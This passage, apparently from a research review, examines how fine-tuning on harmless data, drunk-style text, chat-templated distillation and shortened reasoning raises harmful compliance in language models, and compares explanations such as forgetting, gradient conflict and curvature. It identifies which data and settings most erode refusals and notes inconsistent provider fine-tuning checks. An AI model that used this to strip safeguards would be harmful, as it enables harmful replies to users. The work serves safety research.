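These are among the largest effects reported for harmless data, but they were probably larger because the model had received little safety training. Alssum and colleagues started from a model with none and taught it to refuse with 10,000 examples. Commercial developers do far more than this. The refusals were also easy to preserve. When the researchers mixed 250 safety examples into the maths training and penalised the model for changing its predictions on them, the rate of harmful replies fell from 66.0% to 0.5%. The share of maths problems that the model solved fell from 24.8% to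 22.0%.

Even fine-tuning on the same content can have different effects in different languages. Hawkins and colleagues translated 1,000 harmless English questions and answers into eight other languages, then fine-tuned six instruction-tuned models, with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, on the originals and translations. Counting repeats and variations, they compared 357 models on SORRY-Bench, both in English and in the language of training. The table gives the results for five of the six models after one epoch.

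| Model | Compliance when tested in English | Compliance when tested in the training language |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | Rose sharply for every language except Irish | Rose sharply for every language except Irish |
| Gemma-3-4B | Almost unchanged after English, usually lower after other languages | Rose sharply, fourfold for Portuguese |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Rose for every language | Rose for some languages and fell for others |
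| Llama-3.2-3B | Rose for every language | Rose only for English, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Fell for every language except Chinese | Fell for every language except Chinese |

Scores on a short general-knowledge test did not vary consistently with these changes across models, so a developer could not have used the scores as a warning. A safety test in English would not have detected the fourfold rise in the Gemma model trained on Portuguese. The fall in Qwen3-0.6B is weak evidence that the model became more cautious, because it also answered fewer harmless requests after training, which suggests that the training had damaged it.

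The 2026 paper *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that LoRA training on harmless data raised the refusal rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama Instruct model from 82% to 95%. Hawkins and colleagues saw the opposite change in a Llama model of the same size when they tested it in English, so the direction of the shift depends on the data and settings as well as on the model.

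### Resistance under attack

All of these experiments put harmful requests to the models in plain words, without a jailbreak, although some of the papers call the result an attack success rate. To test models under attack, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six datasets, two of them harmful. They ran three automated attacks that search for text that makes the model comply, with up to five attempts per request. Their percentages correspond to 80 requests per attack, or 240 for each model.

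| Training data | Average ASR | Successes out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18.8% | 45 |
| Electrical engineering | 20.0% | 48 |
| Alpaca | 20.4% | 49 |
| Law | 21.7% | 52 |
| Cybersecurity | 21.7% | 52 |
| Harmful requests, first set | 42.5% | 102 |
| Harmful requests, second set | 61.7% | 148 |

The harmless datasets added between three and seven successful attacks, which could easily be chance. At the initial attack success rate, a modest change in the model's tendency to comply should have been visible. The legal and cybersecurity data changed that tendency by about 0.2 on the log-odds scale, while the more damaging of the harmful datasets changed it by 1.9. For a commercially trained model and ordinary professional data, the best direct measurement of jailbreak resistance is close to a null result. Scores on four capability benchmarks stayed nearly the same after the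 harmless training.

Pandey and colleagues also looked for features of the data that predict lower resistance. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two rankings agree. Six features had a statistically significant association with ASR:

| Feature of the training data | Correlation with ASR |
|---|---|
| Length of responses | 0.71 |
| Toxicity of prompts | 0.71 |
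| Toxicity of responses | 0.70 |
| Variety of words in prompts | 0.61 |
| Positive sentiment in prompts | −0.66 |
| Variety of words in responses | −0.71 |

Readability had no significant association, and neither did the similarity between prompts and responses.

These correlations rest on very little data. The reported p-values match a sample of 18, which three attacks on each of six tuned models would give. But each dataset has only one value for each feature, so there are only six independent cases. With six cases, a correlation of 0.71 has a p-value above 0.1. The two harmful datasets also had the longest average responses and by far the most toxic prompts, so the correlations may mostly reflect the difference between harmful and harmless data. Response length and word variety are also nearly the same feature, because longer texts repeat more words.

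A further analysis tested whether the features act by changing the model's activations during training. It attributed 93% of the effect of prompt toxicity to such changes, but it used the same six datasets. The paper offers hypotheses about which data to check, but it doesn't show that long answers, for example, are dangerous in themselves.

### Learning rate, epochs and LoRA settings

The learning rate sets the size of each update. *Benign Samples Matter!* (2025) trained Llama-type chat models at different rates and found that harmfulness rose once the rate exceeded 5 × 10⁻⁵, then levelled off. Harmfulness also varied with batch size, the number of examples used for each update, and was highest at batch sizes between 10 and 20. The researchers had selected harmless examples that did unusual damage, so these thresholds may not hold for ordinary data. A low rate does not guarantee safety either,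 since Fraser and colleagues saw compliance rise at 2 × 10⁻⁵.

Studies disagree about how the number of fine-tuning epochs affects safety. According to Fraser and colleagues' review of earlier work, Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that harmfulness fell slightly between one epoch and five, whereas Lyu and colleagues found that it generally rose with longer training. In Fraser and colleagues' own runs, harmfulness either kept rising or stayed at its new, higher level. Hawkins and colleagues trained every model for one epoch and again for three, and found that the safety effects were most acute after one, so stopping after a single epoch is an unreliable protection.

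LoRA adds two more settings. It replaces a weight matrix *W* with

*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*)*BA*

where *B* and *A* are the small matrices that it trains. The rank *r* is the number of columns in *B* and of rows in *A*, so it limits how complex the change can be. The ratio α/*r* scales the change up or down. Hawkins and colleagues mostly used a ratio of 8, which is high, but compliance also shifted when they repeated some runs with a ratio of 2. Across studies the ratio is a poor guide to damage. Alssum and colleagues used a ratio of only 0.5 and recorded some of the largest effects, while Pandey and colleagues used 2 and recorded some of the smallest, though their models and data also differed.

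There is little direct evidence on how rank affects safety in language models. *SPQR* (2025) compared ranks of 4, 8 and 16 in models that generate images from text and found that harmless training removed more safety at higher ranks. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that a rank of 1 was enough to add refusal to a reasoning model with 14 billion weights. Applying LoRA only to the MLP layers, which process each token separately, was also enough. A change that small could presumably weaken refusal too, so a low rank may not protect a language model.

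Two studies looked at what LoRA training does inside the model. *SaLoRA* (2025) used a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's activations, to recognise unsafe prompts and safe replies to them in Llama-2-7B-Chat. After LoRA training, the original probe's accuracy fell by more than 10% at every layer. The information may have moved to a different direction in the activations rather than been lost. Pandey and colleagues found that the LoRA matrices grew most in a few layers, including layers 17, 24 and 31, especially when the data were harmful. They did not test whether leaving those layers unchanged would preserve refusal.

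### Writing style

*In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities* (Shetty, Joshi and Kanhere, 2026) studied models made to write like drunk people. The researchers fine-tuned four models on about 57,000 messages from a Reddit forum about drinking and a website that publishes late-night texts. They also tried instructing the models to write as if drunk. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard benchmark, that each model then fulfilled.

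| Model | Instructed to write as if drunk | Fine-tuned on drunk messages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 31% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76% | 63% |
| Mistral-7B | 90% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 21% | 41% |

Fine-tuning had a larger effect than the instruction in two models and a smaller effect in the other two. It is hard to say how much of the 41% or 51% comes from the changed weights, because the researchers also put an instruction before each request when they tested the fine-tuned models. Their main comparison includes other jailbreaks but not the unmodified models answering the requests as written. The other jailbreaks cannot replace that baseline, because their success rates against Llama-2-7B ranged from 0% to 90%.

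The privacy results do have a baseline. *"Drunk" AI is terrible at keeping secrets* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the original GPT-4 judged it acceptable to reveal a confidence in 6% of test scenarios. The figure rose to 54% with the instruction and 75% after fine-tuning.

The controls in Shetty and colleagues' study suggest that more than style is involved in weakening a model's safeguards. Information Age's *UNSW researchers got AI 'drunk'* (2026) had presented the finding as proof that a seemingly cosmetic change of style weakens them. Training models on ordinary conversations with inserted typing errors had a much smaller effect. An instruction to be sober but uninhibited also generally had less effect than the drunk persona. Toxic language is not the main cause, because removing the roughly 11,000 toxic messages from the training data did not lower the success rate. The remaining explanation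 is some combination of messy writing and a careless, disinhibited attitude, and that attitude is a matter of content as much as style.

### The prompt template during distillation

Distillation trains a small "student" model to match the token probabilities of a larger "teacher". Developers usually format the training examples with a chat template, which adds special markers where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Budathoki and colleagues distilled three pairs of models on the Dolly dataset, once with the chat template and once with plain text. They then tested every student with the chat template, as users would encounter it. The table shows the share of plainly worded harmful requests that each student fulfilled.

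| Student and benchmark | Before distillation | Distilled on plain text | Distilled with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

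The chat template did more damage than plain text in every row, even though the examples were otherwise identical. It also made the students better at following instructions. With plain text, Qwen hardly changed.

Distilling on plain text protects models less broadly than the table suggests. When Budathoki and colleagues also tested the students in plain text, those distilled on plain text fulfilled far more SORRY-Bench requests than the originals did in that format, with increases of 15 points for Llama, 21 for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. Much of the damage therefore seems tied to the format of the training data, so a test in another format can miss it.

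The researchers also gave the student and the teacher different formats. In their results, a match between the two formats seems to matter more than the student's format, which they concluded matters most. On HarmBench, the Llama student's compliance stayed close to its original 12.2% when only the student (13.4%) or only the teacher (11.4%) used the chat template. It rose to 39.8% when both used it and to 29.8% when neither did. One possible reason is that a student learns less from a teacher whose inputs look different, and so changes less.

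When half the fine-tuning examples were in plain text and half used the full chat template, Gemma's compliance on SORRY-Bench was 38.9%, about midway between the results for each format alone, and the model kept nearly all the gain in instruction-following. With the same mixture, Llama's compliance on HarmBench was 23.1%, lower than with either format alone.

Budathoki and colleagues also compared the orientation of the refusal direction before and after distillation, on a scale where 1 means no change. The score stayed between 0.97 and 0.99 when distillation used plain text, but fell to between 0.53 and 0.75 when it used the chat template. However, Llama's compliance on HarmBench more than doubled after plain-text distillation even though its score was 0.97, so the direction does not fully predict behaviour.

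### Training for shorter reasoning

Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, which takes time and money, so developers train them to reason more briefly. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how this training affects safety. They gave each model the 400 plainly worded harmful requests in HarmBench before and after the training, and calculated the share of safe replies.

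The original Qwen3-8B gave safe replies to 68.8% of requests. Two versions of a method called L1, which uses reinforcement learning to hold a model to a length limit, reduced this to 58.8% and 58.0%. TokenSkip, which removes the less useful tokens from the reasoning, reduced it only to 65.3%. Pruning the reasoning of QwQ-32B-Preview, the largest model in the study, reduced its share of safe replies from 64.2% to 54.2%. L1 had almost no effect on a small model with 1.5 billion weights (21.5% before and 20.3% or 20.8% after), but that model refused few requests to begin with.

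Shorter reasoning does not seem to cause the loss. On these requests, TokenSkip's reasoning was safer and slightly shorter than that of either L1 version. Zeng and colleagues also used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train models on pairs of replies in which the better one was shorter. In DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, this cut the average reasoning on HarmBench from 1,378 tokens to 376 and raised the share of safe replies from 71.5% to 82.2%. The same training lowered Qwen3-8B's share slightly, to 65.0%. The experiment does not separate the effect of DPO from that of the data, which came from general collections of human and AI preferences.

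The researchers ran each model once at temperature zero, so they can't tell how much the results would vary if they repeated the training. They checked the judge model against human labels on 513 replies and found 90% agreement. A ten-point drop is 40 requests out of 400, which is probably too large to be explained by judging errors, but differences of three or four points need more caution.

Qwen3-8B also became more likely to carry out harmful tasks as an agent. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that take several steps and require tools, its completion score rose from 55.5% to about 61% or 62% after L1 training. Its accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test also improved by one to two points, so a developer who checked only capability scores would have missed the increase in harmful behavior.

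### From small open models to frontier models

Most of these results come from models with 8 billion weights or fewer. In Hawkins and colleagues' study, models with 3 or 4 billion weights generally shifted less than those with 1 billion or fewer, but that range is too narrow to predict how models many times larger would behave. Frontier models also go through more extensive safety training, and comparing Alssum and colleagues' results with Pandey and colleagues' suggests that this training could matter more than size.

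The few experiments on closed models give mixed results. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on Dolly and Alpaca through OpenAI's service, it fulfilled fewer unsafe requests than the original, whereas fine-tuning made their open models fulfill more. However, some of the tuned GPT-4o-mini's hateful replies were more toxic than any from the original. According to the service's log, OpenAI tested the tuned model against its usage policies before releasing it. OpenAI may also have added other safeguards during or after training, so the result applies to the service as a whole and does not isolate how harmless data affects a larger model's weights.

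Such safeguards are inconsistent. OpenAI's checks stopped Shetty and colleagues from fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on the drunk messages but let them fine-tune GPT-4, which then fulfilled 41% of harmful requests. All three OpenAI models are now well behind the most capable models. Outsiders can fine-tune a closed model only in the ways its developer allows.

The findings from small models apply most directly to open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them without a provider's checks. But the models tested are much smaller than the largest open-weight models. The largest open model in these experiments has 32 billion weights, and Zeng and colleagues tested only one shortened version of it.

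## Explanations of why harmless training weakens refusal

Ordinary instruction data contain no examples of helping with harmful requests, yet training on them can greatly weaken refusal, even in a commercially trained model. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 0.7% of plainly worded harmful requests before training. After 200 LoRA updates on any of three collections of general or programming instructions, it complied with between 34% and 59%. Pandey and colleagues found almost no change in the same model under attack. Differences in training settings, requests or judging could explain the gap.

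Training on maths problems or medical questions mostly left refusal intact in Cao and colleagues' models, so a good explanation must also account for why only some harmless data weaken refusal. More than one of the proposed explanations can be right, because some concern the data and others concern what changes inside the model.

### Forgetting

A network that learns a new task often gets worse at an older one, because the updates overwrite weights that the older task relied on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Alssum and colleagues treat safety training as the first task and fine-tuning on the customer's data as the second. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises only the loss on the second task, so nothing stops the loss on the first from rising. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists a related explanation called elasticity, in which a model returns towards its pre-trained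 behaviour because pre-training used far more data than safety training did.

The best evidence that harmless training makes models forget to refuse is that mixing in safety examples helps preserve refusal. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two chat models on programming, German summaries and science questions, one after another. In some runs they mixed in 500 safety examples and trained the model either to give the safe replies supplied with the examples or only to match the original model's token probabilities on them. The table gives averages over three task orders.

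| Training | Mistral-7B: harmful requests fulfilled | Mistral-7B: harmless requests refused | Llama-3-8B: harmful requests fulfilled | Llama-3-8B: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Tasks and supplied safe replies | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Tasks and matching the original | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |

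Matching the original model's probabilities kept behaviour close to the original's, as one would expect if forgetting were the problem. But training on the tasks alone also made Llama far more willing to answer a benchmark of harmless questions that only look dangerous. The model seems to have become more willing to comply with all requests, which could happen without it forgetting which ones are harmful.

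The increase in ASR also depended on what the model had learned before. Training on science questions raised Llama's ASR by 4.6 points when it came first, but by 12.9 or 21.7 points when it came last. On the log-odds scale, the three increases are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9. Much of the difference in points arises because the later runs began with an ASR closer to 50%, where the same change in log-odds adds more points, so accumulated forgetting explains at most part of it.

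Cao and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned models lose the ability to distinguish harmful from harmless requests. For each original model, they trained a linear probe to tell the two apart using the activations at the last token of the request, then applied the frozen probe to the fine-tuned versions. In all 138 fine-tuned versions, the probe ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one at least 99.87% of the time, including in a model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

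The near-perfect score partly reflects the test data, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections and may differ in style. With requests from other collections, the models that had lost refusal kept a median of 84% of the original separation. Some information may therefore fade, but too little to explain why a model complies with most harmful requests.

### Conflicting gradients

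Each training example produces a gradient, and an update moves the weights in the opposite direction. Let *g*user be the gradient of the customer's task and *g*safe the gradient of a loss that measures refusal. A small update of size η on the task changes the safety loss by about

−η (*g*user · *g*safe)

If the dot product is negative, the safety loss rises, and researchers say the gradients conflict. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports such conflicts in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. In a narrower version of the explanation, a few outlying examples are responsible for weakening refusal, since earlier work found that some harmless examples do far more damage than others.

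This account comes with a repair. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) removes the part of the task gradient that opposes safety:

*g*′ = *g*user − [(*g*user · *g*safe) / ‖*g*safe‖²] *g*safe

For example, if *g*user is (3, −1) and *g*safe is (0, 2), the dot product is −2 and the corrected gradient is (3, 0). The model still learns the task through the first weight, but the update does not change the second.

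*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that conflicting outliers are sufficient to break refusal but not necessary. To test whether the outliers were necessary, the team ranked Alpaca examples by conflict in September 2026, using two published methods, and trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 lowest-conflict examples. ASR rose from 6.2% to 52.7% with one ranking and to 66.7% with the other, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. Two versions of the model with extra safety training started at 0% and ended between 54% and 71%, and in one case the low-conflict examples did more damage than random ones.

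The result is stronger evidence against the outlier version than against conflict in general. The rankings use gradients computed at one fixed set of weights, and an example that conflicts little there may conflict more after the weights change. The training was also aggressive enough that about 25 updates cut the model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 68.6% to 55.0%. LoRA training on 100 examples left ASR at 2.4%, and it took 5,000 examples to raise it to 44.8%.

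### Similarity between the fine-tuning data and the safety data

Fine-tuning may weaken refusal more when its examples resemble those that taught the model to refuse. The model would have learned to refuse from a narrow range of inputs, and further training on that range would overwrite what it learned. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested this by varying the safety data, which outsiders usually cannot change.

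They trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on general instructions and a set of safety examples, chosen to be either the most or the least similar to the later task, as measured by the model's activations. They then fine-tuned each resulting model on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations with summaries. The table gives the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe reply.

| Safety examples | Before fine-tuning | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
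|---|---|---|---|
| All 7,774 | 3.3% | 32.3% | 29.7% |
| 5,000 most similar | 7.0% | 44.7% | 39.0% |
| 5,000 at random | 6.7% | 41.3% | 36.7% |
| 5,000 least similar | 6.7% | 39.7% | 35.7% |
| 1,000 most similar | 21.7% | 48.3% | 55.0% |
| 1,000 at random | 21.7% | 56.3% | 48.7% |
| 1,000 least similar | 21.3% | 45.3% | 47.7% |

The least similar examples always produced the safest model. This was also true for Llama-2-13B, where the gap between the most and least similar examples reached 10.33 points on SAMSum. But similarity explains only a small part of the damage. With 5,000 safety examples, training on Alpaca raised unsafe replies by 38 points in the high-similarity model and by 33 in the low-similarity one. The number of safety examples mattered more than their similarity. One random set also did worse than its high-similarity counterpart, which a simple similarity rule cannot explain.

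Similarity between a model's safety training and the later training data might still help explain why the same dataset affects models differently. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, training on maths problems raised compliance with harmful requests by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B and by much less in every other model. The models had received different safety training, but the study did not compare that training with the maths problems.

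### Curvature

Refusal depends on a small part of a model. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose a three-step theory of how training on an unrelated task can weaken refusal. They accept that the first update should hardly change that part, but argue that the path of training then bends towards it.

The first step gives the cost of moving. Let Δθ be the movement away from the aligned model's weights. Springer and colleagues measure refusal by the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal replies, and the loss is the amount by which this falls. They assume that the starting model is optimal. The slope there is then zero, as at the bottom of a valley, so the loss depends on the curvature:

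loss ≈ ½ Δθᵀ*F*Δθ

*F* is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the model's predictions change as its parameters move in each direction. The theory assumes that nearly all the curvature lies in a few sensitive directions. If the parameters move a distance *s* within those directions, and λ is the smallest curvature among them, the loss is at least about ½λ*s*².

The second step describes the path. Springer and colleagues idealise training as gradient flow, in which the weights move continuously against the gradient *g* of the fine-tuning loss. After a short time *t*,

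Δθ ≈ −*tg* + ½*t*²(∇*g*)*g*

The first term is a straight line. The second is an acceleration that arises because the gradient changes as the weights move, and ∇*g* is the matrix of those rates of change. Suppose that the part of *g* in the sensitive directions is at most ε, which is tiny, and that the part of the acceleration in those directions is at least γ. Then

*s* ≥ ½γ*t*² − ε*t*

apart from terms in *t*³ and higher. The displacement into the sensitive directions therefore grows roughly as γ*t*².

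The third step combines the two results. If ε is small enough to ignore, the loss is at least about

½λ(½γ*t*²)² = λγ²*t*⁴/8

Doubling the training time multiplies this by 16 (2⁴). Springer and colleagues use the name "Alignment Instability Condition" for the three requirements together: concentrated curvature, a first gradient with almost no component in the sensitive directions, and an acceleration into those directions.

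A model with two weights, *x* and *y*, shows how this works. Its refusal loss is 50*y*², so only *y* affects refusal and λ is 100. Its fine-tuning loss is −*x* − 0.02*xy*. At the starting point (0, 0), the gradient of the fine-tuning loss is (−1, 0), so training at first moves only *x*. As *x* grows, the gradient's second component becomes −0.02*x*, so training also pushes *y* upward. Here γ is 0.02.

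| Time | *x* | *y* | Refusal loss | Typical probability of an ideal refusal, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 99.5% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 92% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.16 | 1.28 | 28% |

By time 4 the model has lost most of its refusal, even though it has moved 25 times as far in the harmless direction as in the sensitive one. A test at time 1 would have found almost nothing wrong.

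The example also shows that curvature can produce conflicting gradients. The safety gradient starts at zero, so there is no conflict at first. At time 1 the safety gradient is (0, 1) and the task gradient is about (−1, −0.02), so their dot product is negative. Gradient surgery at every step would remove the push on *y* and preserve refusal. The theory therefore counts against methods that block a fixed set of directions once, before training, but Springer and colleagues acknowledge that continually updated projections could avoid the problem.

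Each assumption limits what the theory covers. Real models are not optimal at refusing, although an appendix replaces this assumption with a weaker one. Real training takes finite steps on small batches, usually with an optimiser that rescales the gradient. "Early training" also has a lower limit, because the curvature term exceeds the ε*t* term only after time 2ε/γ.

The proof also has a gap. Its formula for the loss has an error that can grow with the cube of the total distance moved, including movement in harmless directions. That distance grows in proportion to *t*, so the error can grow as *t*³, which is larger than *t*⁴ when *t* is small. The proof drops this error in its last line, so the quartic law needs a further assumption to keep the error small. The two-weight example avoids the problem because its refusal loss is exactly quadratic. The proof ends with γ²*t*⁴ because its formal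 definition of γ already includes the curvature. Here γ measures plain displacement, so λ appears separately.

Springer and colleagues' experiments test only the first part of the theory. In Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, they estimated *F* from 100 safe replies and found that a few directions accounted for most of the curvature. An estimate from 100 replies can show curvature in at most 100 directions, so some of this concentration comes from the method.

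They then measured how much the weight changes from seven fine-tuning runs overlapped with the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, overlap mostly separated the damaging datasets from the safe ones, with one clear exception. When they used LoRA, overlap had no clear relationship with harm. Some of the damaging data was not harmless, since it consisted of bad medical advice or risky financial advice. They did not measure γ or check whether loss grows as *t*⁴.

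Other evidence on timing does not look like quartic growth. In the runs that weakened refusal, Cao and colleagues found that compliance rose 22 points over 200 updates, with 9 of those points coming in the first 25 updates. If compliance had grown as the fourth power of time throughout, those 25 updates would have produced about 1/4,000 of the increase. Compliance is not the same as the theory's loss, but any quartic phase must have been short.

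### Disrupted routing

Guo and colleagues propose that safety training largely preserves a model's knowledge of harm and adds a link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. Fine-tuning then disrupts that link.

Cao and colleagues' strongest evidence for this comes from a second frozen probe, applied at the last token of the chat template, just before the reply begins. In models whose compliance had risen by at least 10 points, the separation between harmful and harmless requests fell to a median of 38% of its original size, compared with 87% in the other models. Across all 138 models, larger rises in compliance went with smaller separations (rank correlation −0.87). Within a model, the harmful requests it answered had moved furthest towards the harmless side at this token, although they had looked just as harmful as the others at the end of the request itself.

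After fine-tuning, a probe at this token also became worse at separating requests by length, but this decline followed the loss of refusal much less closely. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim, because a probe shows what information the activations contain, not whether the model uses it.

Refusal also returns quickly. After the 100-example run, Guo and colleagues brought ASR back to 0% with ten safety examples, and 50 were enough after a 5,000-example run. A model that had to relearn what counts as harmful would presumably need more. Starting the reply with a refusal phrase also cut ASR, from 59.6% to 2.1% in one model. This is weaker evidence that safety knowledge survives, because Qi, Panda and colleagues got a similar effect in base models that had never had safety training.

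The two studies disagree about where in the network the damage begins. Guo and colleagues place it in the final layers. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, their measure of safety curvature rose 11.2-fold in one part of the last layer, while the same measure for science questions rose 1.2-fold. Copying the last layer's activations from the intact model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the lead that refusal words had held over compliance words. But the last layer feeds directly into the choice of the next token, so copying its activations would carry over the intact model's decision regardless of where the damage began. Cao and colleagues saw damaged and undamaged models diverge between 30% and 69% of the way through the network. The damage may therefore start in the middle layers and become strongest near the output.

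Guo and colleagues' measurements also fit awkwardly with Springer and colleagues' curvature theory, which requires sharp curvature at the start. Safety training had flattened the safety curvature by a factor of about 100 in most layers. A small λ is consistent with the theory but makes the predicted loss small. Lost refusal may cause part of the later sharpening, because Guo and colleagues calculate curvature from the gradients of refusal replies. These gradients shrink as a model becomes certain of those replies and grow again when it becomes less certain, whatever the reason.

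### A learned shift from refusing to complying

The routing explanation covers what breaks, but not why harmless data would break it. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the model learns to replace refusals with answers and applies this too widely. Harmful data teach this directly, but harmless data can also teach it if they train the model to answer prompts it would have refused.

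Their controlled experiment from October 2026 found that two conditions must both hold for harmless training to weaken refusal. The training must require a large change from refusing to answering, and the model must be unable to make that change by learning a narrow surface cue. Two harmless datasets initially had almost the same refusal rate, 91% and 94%. After training on the first, which had no such cue, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an ASR of 69% on 520 harmful requests. After training on the second, which had one, its ASR was 5%. A dataset that had no cue but required only a small change gave an ASR of 11%.

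Wang and colleagues ran each of nine conditions only once and counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. Neither choice probably explains a gap of 64 points, but together they make small differences between conditions unreliable. Across all nine conditions, the initial refusal rate alone barely predicted the damage (rank correlation 0.10).

This account fits two results better than the other accounts do. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's models became more likely to answer both harmless and harmful questions, and Fraser and colleagues found much less damage when they trained a model on its own answers, which require little change in its behaviour.

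This explanation is weakest for ordinary data such as Alpaca, which weakened refusal in all 21 of the LoRA runs that Cao and colleagues made with it on their seven main models. A chat model rarely refuses the kind of request found in Alpaca, so training on it should require little change. Perhaps training on many varied, direct answers makes all direct answers more likely. The second condition might then explain why maths does less harm, since a model can learn to solve maths problems without changing how it treats other requests. No experiment has yet tested that extension of the explanation.

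### Restricting the direction of updates

If direction matters more than distance, restricting the direction of updates should preserve refusal. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, tested this with an "alignment direction", the difference between an aligned model's weights and those of its unaligned base. During fine-tuning, they penalised any movement at right angles to it:

total loss = task loss + *k*‖Δθ⊥‖²

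Here Δθ⊥ is the part of the weight change perpendicular to the alignment direction, and *k* sets the strength of the penalty. The weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat could move about 13 times as far along the alignment direction as along the path of harmful fine-tuning before the model's safety failed. The ratio was about 67 for Gemma-2-9B.

When 10% of the training examples were harmful, the penalty cut unsafe replies from 17.6% to 4.0%, and accuracy on the task, sorting news articles by topic, stayed at 84.3%. When Yang and colleagues reversed the penalty so that it restricted movement along the alignment direction, unsafe replies stayed high at every penalty strength.

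The original penalty restricts nearly every direction in weight space, while the reversed one leaves nearly every direction free, so the original would probably work better even if the alignment direction had no special role. This weakens the reversal as evidence, and a penalty that shortened all updates equally would be a fairer control. On clean data, the method reduced unsafe replies only from 2.4% to 1.6%. Most of the scores differ by multiples of 0.4 points, which suggests that the test used 250 requests and that the reduction was two replies. *AsFT* therefore supports the geometric accounts for harmful data but provides little evidence about harmless data.

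It is also consistent with Springer and colleagues' warning about fixed projections, because the penalty acts at every update and so keeps opposing any drift that curvature causes.

One measurement by Yang and colleagues counts against elasticity, the idea that fine-tuning makes a model spring back towards its base version. If that happened, the weights should move backwards along the alignment direction. Harmful fine-tuning instead moved them almost exactly at right angles to it, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0006. However, refusal may occupy only a small part of the alignment direction, in which case a real reversal could have little effect on the overall angle.

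### Predictions on which the explanations disagree

Several experiments could separate these accounts, because the same intervention should have different results under each.

| Experiment | Prediction of one account | Prediction of another |
|---|---|---|
| Double the training time, very early in a run | Conflicting gradients: refusal loss rises about fourfold | Curvature: it rises about sixteenfold |
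| Block the sensitive directions once, before training | Conflicting gradients: refusal survives | Curvature: refusal erodes as the path bends |
| Use the fine-tuned model's own activations at the end of the request to trigger refusal | Routing: refusal returns without more training | Forgetting: the activations no longer identify harmful requests |
| Replace human answers with the model's own, keeping the questions | Learned shift: little damage | Similarity: damage stays about the same if the new answers are as close to the safety data |
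| Test harmless requests that look dangerous | Learned shift: the model refuses fewer of them | Forgetting the distinction: it treats harmful and harmless requests more alike |

There is already some evidence on the last two rows, from Fraser and colleagues and from Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, and it favours a learned shift. On the third row, Cao and colleagues showed that the information survives but left open whether it can be used to restore refusal.

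The first row would be the most direct test of the quartic law. The fourfold prediction applies when the starting model is optimal and the first gradient already points into the sensitive directions, so that displacement grows in proportion to time and loss grows with the square of time. A researcher would need to save the model after each of the first few dozen updates, keep the learning rate constant, and track the log-probability of refusals rather than ASR, which can jump at a threshold.

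## How a model's architecture affects its resistance

There is little controlled evidence on how a language model's architecture affects its resistance to jailbreaks. Released models that differ in architecture usually come from different developers or different years, so they also differ in their training data and in how much safety training they received. A gap in attack success rate (ASR) between two such models could come from any of these differences.

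To isolate the effect of architecture, a researcher would train two models from scratch on the same text in the same order, with only one component different, such as ordinary layers in one model and mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers in the other. Both models would then get the same safety training and face adaptive attacks with the same budget. The researcher would need to use several random seeds and tune settings such as the learning rate for each design, because a setting that suits one may handicap the other. The right size for the model compared with an MoE is also unclear. GPT-OSS-20B has about 20 billion weights but uses only 3.6 billion on each token, so a dense model (one that uses all its weights on every token) of either size could be a fair comparison.

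Nobody appears to have published this experiment for jailbreak resistance. The best substitutes are older studies of image classifiers, comparisons of chat models that share an architecture, and experiments that attach a new component to an existing model.

### The precedent from image classifiers

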